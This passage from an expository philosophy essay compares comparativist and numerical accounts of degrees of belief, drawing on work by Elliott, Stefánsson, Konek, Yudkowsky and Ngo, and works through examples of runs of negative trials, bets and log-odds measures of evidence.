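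Some decision rules use measures of support that are not probabilities. In 1989 the economist David Schmeidler derived weights that need not be additive from axioms about preferences, much as Savage had derived probabilities. Spohn describes a rule for ranks, by Phan Giang and Prakash Shenoy, which adds where a Bayesian multiplies and takes a minimum where a Bayesian adds. He concedes that some of its recommendations may look implausible. He also sees no clear way to build game theory on such measures, since players in a game may choose their moves at random with set probabilities. He thinks this leaves open whether the problem is with the measures or with the attempts to build a decision theory on them.

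## Are comparisons or numbers the basic form of belief?

A fisherman who has hauled up 100 empty nets may be more confident that the next net will be empty than that he will never catch a fish. He may also have a credence of 0.99 that the next net will be empty. Comparativism is the view that comparisons like the first are basic and that people have numerical credences because of them. On this view, his credence is 0.99 only because of where the claim about the next net stands in his ranking of claims. Opponents think that strength of belief is a quantity in its own right and that a ranking captures only part of it.

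### The case for comparisons

Koopman thought that the numbers were a mathematical construct that could be derived from comparisons only under very special conditions. In *Comparativism and the Measurement of Belief*, Elliott counts Savage, Terrence Fine and H. Orri Stefánsson among those whose work favours comparativism, and places James Hawthorne's work close to it.

One reason to start from comparisons is that people can often judge which of two claims is more likely without having a number in mind. Konek adds that thin evidence may not justify ranking every pair of claims, as precise credences do. Comparisons also depend less on priors than numbers do, since people with very different priors still agree that a longer run of negative trials gives more support to the claim that a positive will never occur.

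The choice of numbers also looks partly arbitrary. In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out that we could convert credences from a 0-to-1 scale to a 1-to-10 scale by multiplying each by 9 and adding 1. If we also adjust the rule for valuing options, the new numbers account for the same preferences.

*What Is 'Real' in Probabilism?* (Stefánsson 2016) argues that comparative beliefs are psychologically real, unlike numerical ones, and concludes that the basic norm of probability applies to comparisons. On this view, someone who thinks "the next 50 trials will all be negative" is more likely than "the next trial will be negative" has made a mistake in the ranking itself, whatever numbers we attach to it.

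### What "half as likely" means

By Laplace's rule, the chance of a positive result on the next trial is 1/12 after 10 negatives and half that, 1/24, after 22. But if only the order of these numbers is real, we could just as well square them both, and then the second would be a quarter of the first. Critics of comparativism therefore ask what "half as likely" can mean for someone whose beliefs are only comparisons.

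Elliott, himself a critic, thinks this argument proves too much, since it would also make ratios of length meaningless. We could measure rods on a scale where laying them end to end multiplies their numbers instead of adding them. A rod would still be five times as long as another if it matched five copies of the other laid end to end, whichever scale we used.

We add lengths by laying objects end to end. Comparativists look for a similar way to combine beliefs, and they usually choose joining incompatible claims with "or". Under Stefánsson's Ratio Principle, for example, A is twice as probable as B if A is equivalent to "B or C", where C is incompatible with B and equally probable.

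Comparisons between trial outcomes can sometimes establish how many times likelier one outcome is than another. Suppose a person has seen ten negatives and treats the trials as exchangeable. For the next two trials, they then consider "positive, then negative" and "negative, then positive" equally likely. So they consider "exactly one of the next two will be positive" twice as likely as "positive, then negative", without having to assign a probability to either.

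Comparing 1/12 with 1/24 is harder, because the two beliefs rest on different evidence. No C can be joined to "trial 23 will be positive", as judged after 22 negatives, to give "trial 11 will be positive", as judged after 10. Judging both claims from before the first trial doesn't help. Under Laplace's rule, "ten negatives, then a positive" has an initial probability of 1/132, and "22 negatives, then a positive" has 1/552. The ratio is now more than four instead of two, because the longer run of negatives is itself less likely.

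A fair lottery with 24 tickets solves the problem. After 10 negatives, the person is as confident of a positive result as they are that either ticket 1 or ticket 2 will win. After 22, they are as confident of a positive result as they are that ticket 1 will win. C is a win for ticket 2. This works if the trials have no bearing on the lottery, and if the person should be equally confident on both occasions that ticket 1 will win.

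Without a lottery, or some other way of splitting claims into equally likely parts, the needed C may not exist. Someone who considers only "never" and "sometimes", and thinks "never" is more likely, can't use the principle to find out how much more likely it is.

### How a ranking changes with the evidence

A natural rule for updating a ranking is that, after learning E, a person should be at least as confident in A as in B exactly when they were previously at least as confident in "A and E" as in "B and E". If probabilities represent the old ranking, ordinary Bayesian updating gives probabilities that represent the new one. The rule cannot handle evidence that the person ranked equal to an impossibility.

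This is enough to show that a growing run supports "never" without any numbers:

1. After n negatives, a person's ranking of "never" against heads on a fair coin depends on how they initially ranked "never" against "heads, and the first n trials are negative".
2. "Never" already entails that the first n trials are negative, so a longer run leaves that side of the comparison unchanged.
3. The other side becomes a stronger claim with each negative, and a stronger claim cannot rank higher.
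4. So once "never" has overtaken heads, no further negative can reverse the order.

But the rule can't make up for a claim's starting too low. If "never" starts out ranked equal to an impossibility, it stays there, just as a credence of zero stays at zero. If it starts above an impossibility but below every finite string of heads, it never ranks above any of them, however long the run.

The same proof doesn't work for "next", because each new negative strengthens the claims on both sides. A proof for "next" requires the person to treat the trials as exchangeable, which they can do using only comparisons, by ranking sequences of the same length as equally likely if they contain the same number of positives. If the series is endless and the ranking includes a coin tossed as often as we like, the ranking determines a unique set of probabilities, and the earlier proof that confidence in "next"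 never falls applies.

Without the coin, two people can agree on every comparison about the trials and still learn differently. These are their credences about two trials:

| Results | One person | The other person |
|---|---|---|
| Both negative | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Negative, then positive | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Positive, then negative | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Both positive | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Two people can rank all 16 claims about two trials in the same order but respond differently to a negative on the first. One treats the trials as independent, so their credence in a negative on the second stays at 0.70. The other learns from the first result, so their credence rises from 0.68 to 0.71.

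Konek uses a similar pair of credences, about two blood tests, to show what the numbers leave undetermined. If credences only measure a ranking, the difference between the two people who hold them isn't real, and neither has a view on whether one test result is evidence about the other. Konek also describes a less strict version, in which people have such views in addition to their comparisons, and credences measure both together. Conditional comparisons would also distinguish the two people, since only one of them is more confident in a second negative given a first.

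### Same ranking, different bets

Elliott argues that differences in credence between people who rank possibilities the same way show up in what they choose. Suppose two people both find "never" exactly as likely as "sometimes", and both think the first positive is more likely to come within the next 1,000 trials ("soon") than after them ("late"). Their rankings are identical, but one has credences of 0.36 in "soon" and 0.14 in "late", and the other has 0.30 and 0.20.

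Each of them can now take a bet that pays $10 if "soon" is true, costs $20 if "late" is true, and does nothing if "never" is true. The bet is worth taking only if "soon" is more than twice as likely as "late". The first person expects to gain 80 cents and the second to lose a dollar, so only the first takes it. A comparativist who uses only the two people's rankings has to say that their beliefs are the same.

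Conditional comparisons don't always determine credences precisely enough to evaluate a bet. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* gives two sets of credences in three possibilities, one of 4/8, 3/8 and 1/8 and the other of 5/10, 4/10 and 1/10, which agree on every conditional comparison. A bet that pays $2 on the second possibility and costs $7 on the third loses 12.5 cents on average with the first set and gains 10 cents with the second.

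A comparativist can answer that real people also have views about dice and coins. The person whose degree of belief in "soon" is 0.36 finds it more likely than rolling a one or a two, and the person at 0.30 does not. According to the draft, assuming that such comparisons exist isn't enough, because the comparativist must also show that they always have the structure needed to fix the ratios. Some people may never have compared "soon" with a die roll, and both sides then have to rely on how such people would rank claims or bet.

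In another of Elliott's cases, Sally reads sceptical philosophers and decides to be at most 99% confident of anything, even that it will either rain or not rain. She shrinks all her credences into the range from 0.01 to 0.99, which leaves their ranking unchanged. She now prefers $90 to a gamble that pays $100 if it rains or doesn't rain and costs $1,000 otherwise, because the gamble is worth $89 to her. Someone with the same ranking and full confidence in logical truths would value it at $100. Her choice is easy to understand if she really has doubts about logic, but it makes no sense if the ranking is all there is to her beliefs.

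James Joyce warned that changing the scale of credence without also changing the rule for calculating expected value can make a change of units look like a change of belief. Elliott accepts the warning but denies that it applies here. It would apply only if people always completely believed the claim they believe most, and that is the point in dispute.

### People who rank badly

Real people also break the axioms on which the Ratio Principle depends. In one experiment, people read a description of a woman called Linda, and many judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. Suppose someone's confidence is 0.3 in the first claim and 0.2 in the second. If confidence added up as lengths do, their confidence that she is a bank teller but not a feminist would be 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Yet people who make this mistake may differ in how much more confident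 they are in the first claim than in the second, and Elliott thinks that their bets would reveal the difference.

Comparativists have several replies:

- They can use the nearest coherent ranking. Elliott objects that this gives the wrong ratios for the beliefs the person really has, and so the wrong predictions about their bets.
- They can restrict the theory to ideally rational people. But if ratios come from the structure of a ranking, Elliott argues, this should hold for everyone, and ordinary people plainly have stronger and weaker beliefs.
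- They can weaken the axioms. Elliott, in *‘Ramseyfying’ Probabilistic Comparativism*, develops this option and finds the weakest axioms that preserve the analogy with measuring mass. On natural assumptions, the Linda mistake breaks even those.

The restriction to rational people seems more acceptable for the running example, because how much 1,000 negatives should support "never" is a question about rational belief. An account with this restriction poorly describes the participants who rated one clean study against 50.

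### Comparing people, and runs

People also say that one person is more confident in "never" than another. Each person has a separate ranking, and neither ranking contains this comparison. Stefánsson solves this by assuming that any two rational people are equally confident in a tautology and equally confident in a contradiction. We can then compare how far each person's confidence in "never" lies below the top of their own scale.

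In *What is ‘Real’ in Interpersonal Comparisons of Confidence*, Elliott replies with a parody. In a finite universe, we can order all objects by mass and by volume, with the whole universe at the top of each order and zero mass or volume at the bottom. If we assume that the universe has as much mass as volume, we can compare any object's mass with any other's volume. These comparisons are nonsense because the assumption has no basis. Comparativists likewise need a reason to think that two people are equally confident in the propositions at the top of their rankings.

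A natural reason to treat two people's full confidence as equal is that it plays the same role in their decisions. Both would value a prize that depends on a tautology as much as the prize itself. But Elliott points out that the same reasoning applies to every other degree of confidence. If two people each value a gamble as halfway between its better and worse outcomes, we can conclude that both are 50% confident of winning, without considering how either person ranks propositions by confidence.

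The problem also affects "more confident after 1,000 trials than after 10", since one person has different rankings at the two times. A comparativist can avoid it with conditional comparisons, which place "never, given 10 negatives" and "never, given 1,000 negatives" in a single ranking held at one time. The lottery is another solution, but it assumes that the person's confidence in a given ticket is the same at both times. This is the same kind of assumption as assuming that two people are equally confident in a ticket, though it is easier to believe.

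### Other sources for the numbers

Elliott prefers to define every credence through its role in decisions, as in the example of a gamble valued halfway between its outcomes. Such a credence is a ratio of two differences in value. The units of value cancel, as units of speed do in a Mach number, so we can compare different people's credences without comparing how much they value the outcomes.

This doesn't reduce belief to preference. Even the monk who cares about no prize can have credences, because we define them by how they would affect his choices if he began to care about something. Attitudes to risk complicate the measurement, since a cautious person may value an even chance of the better outcome at less than halfway between the two outcomes. Elliott replies that we can correct for this if our decision theory separates attitudes to risk from confidence. The resulting credence depends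 on that theory being right.

Elliott (2024), in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, divides theories of measurement into those based on the internal structure of a system of beliefs and those based on its relation to preferences and desires. Elliott thinks the second kind usually fits Bayesian theories better, but allows that the first may suit some purposes. In *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, presented at Notre Dame in November 2025, Elliott claims only that some meaningful ratios of confidence can't be explained without preferences. Density is a comparable case. Joining two blocks of iron doesn't double the density, so "twice as dense" gets its meaning from how density relates to mass and volume.

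Konek offers an account that keeps comparisons basic and doesn't rely on bets. It gives a claim the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A person's credences are the estimates of these values that best make sense of their ranking of claims by likelihood. Konek's example is a grandmother who predicts the weather from the feeling in her bones and the behaviour of cows. If an app gives a better than even chance of rain, its estimates support her view that rain is more likely than not. She need not have seen the app or have any numbers in mind. The best estimates support her whole ranking as strongly as possible and, among those that do, come closest to being rational.

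Alan Hájek objects that credences can fit a person's ranking without this showing that the person has them. Someone could also represent the person's preferences as the outcome of a war between voodoo spirits, and that wouldn't show that the person contains any spirits. Konek replies that a theory must first say what job a credence does, and then show that the numbers do that job. If estimates support whatever ranking they produce, many numbers may still do the job equally well, as 0.51 and 0.99 do for someone who judges only that "never" is likelier than not.

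### The case for numbers

The strongest argument for numbers comes from decisions with costs. Suppose an insurer charges $5 to cover a loss of $100 if the next trial is positive. On Laplace's rule, the expected loss is $8.33 after 10 negatives and $4.17 after 22, so the insurance is worth buying after the shorter run but not after the longer one. Knowing only that a positive is less likely after 22 negatives than after 10 would not tell anyone when to stop buying the insurance.

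A comparativist can reply that this decision needs only one more comparison, between a positive result and a ticket in a 20-ticket lottery. That is correct, but a different premium needs a comparison with a different lottery, and a bet with several outcomes needs comparisons between mixtures of claims. A person who can make all of these comparisons in effect has a numerical degree of belief, whether the comparisons or the number came first. The number is more practical, because the person can use it to calculate the value of a new bet instead of consulting their ranking again.

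Numbers can also measure evidence. In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* (2008), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends thinking in log odds, the logarithm of the odds on a claim. Multiplying the odds by a Bayes factor adds the factor's logarithm to the log odds. Engineers measure ratios in decibels, where 10 decibels is a factor of 10 and 20 decibels is a factor of 100. Even odds are 0 decibels. Any continuous measure that depends only on the Bayes factor and adds up over independent pieces of evidence must be a multiple of the factor's logarithm, so only the unit is a matter of choice.

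The table applies this to the choice between a rate of 0 and a rate of one in a hundred.

| Negatives so far | Evidence for a rate of 0 | Log odds from a prior of 0.5 | Log odds from a prior of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −20.0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −19.5 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 4.4 | −15.6 |
| 1,000 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 23.7 |

The two people started 20 decibels apart and stay 20 decibels apart, because each negative adds 0.044 decibels for both. This is hard to see from their credences, which are 0.99996 and 0.996 after 1,000 trials. On the decibel scale, 20 negatives are exactly twice as much evidence as 10. A comparativist could accept that too, because a run of 20 consists of two separate runs of 10, each with the same force.

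On this scale a credence of 0 is minus infinity decibels, so no run of negatives can raise it. Yudkowsky's advice to avoid credences of 0 and 1 agrees with Cromwell's Rule.

Log odds are a less useful unit of evidence when the alternative to "never" is a spread of probability over possible rates. People with different spreads get different Bayes factors from the same run of negative trials, so sharing a unit does not make them agree on how much evidence the run provides.

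### Credences in general theories

All of this assumes that the claim is definitely true or false. In the 2024 essay *Why I'm Not a Bayesian*, the researcher Richard Ngo objects that many of the claims people care about are vague, only approximately true, or true only in some contexts. The problem is worst for general theories. Newtonian mechanics is strictly false, so a Bayesian should have a credence near 0 in it, yet engineers rightly rely on it. Ngo thinks people should reason with models, which can be more or less accurate, instead of asking how likely each theory is to be exactly true. His writing from 2025 moves towards a theory of agents as coalitions of smaller agents with their own beliefs and goals, which makes one credence per claim look even less fundamental.

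A Bayesian can reply by assigning credences to a theory's predictions, or to the claim that its errors stay below some limit. This works well for an all-negative run. "The next 50 trials will be negative" is completely definite once people agree on what counts as a positive result, and "the rate is below one in a thousand" allows for exceptions.

"Never" is more exposed to Ngo's objection. Suppose that after 1,000 empty nets, one brings up a fish that is half perch and half something nobody recognises. Whether "never" has turned out false depends on what people meant by "the strange fish", and neither a credence of 0.99 in "never" nor a comparison settles that. Someone who is more confident in "never" than in a coin landing heads needs to know what "never" means just as much as someone with a credence of 0.99 does.
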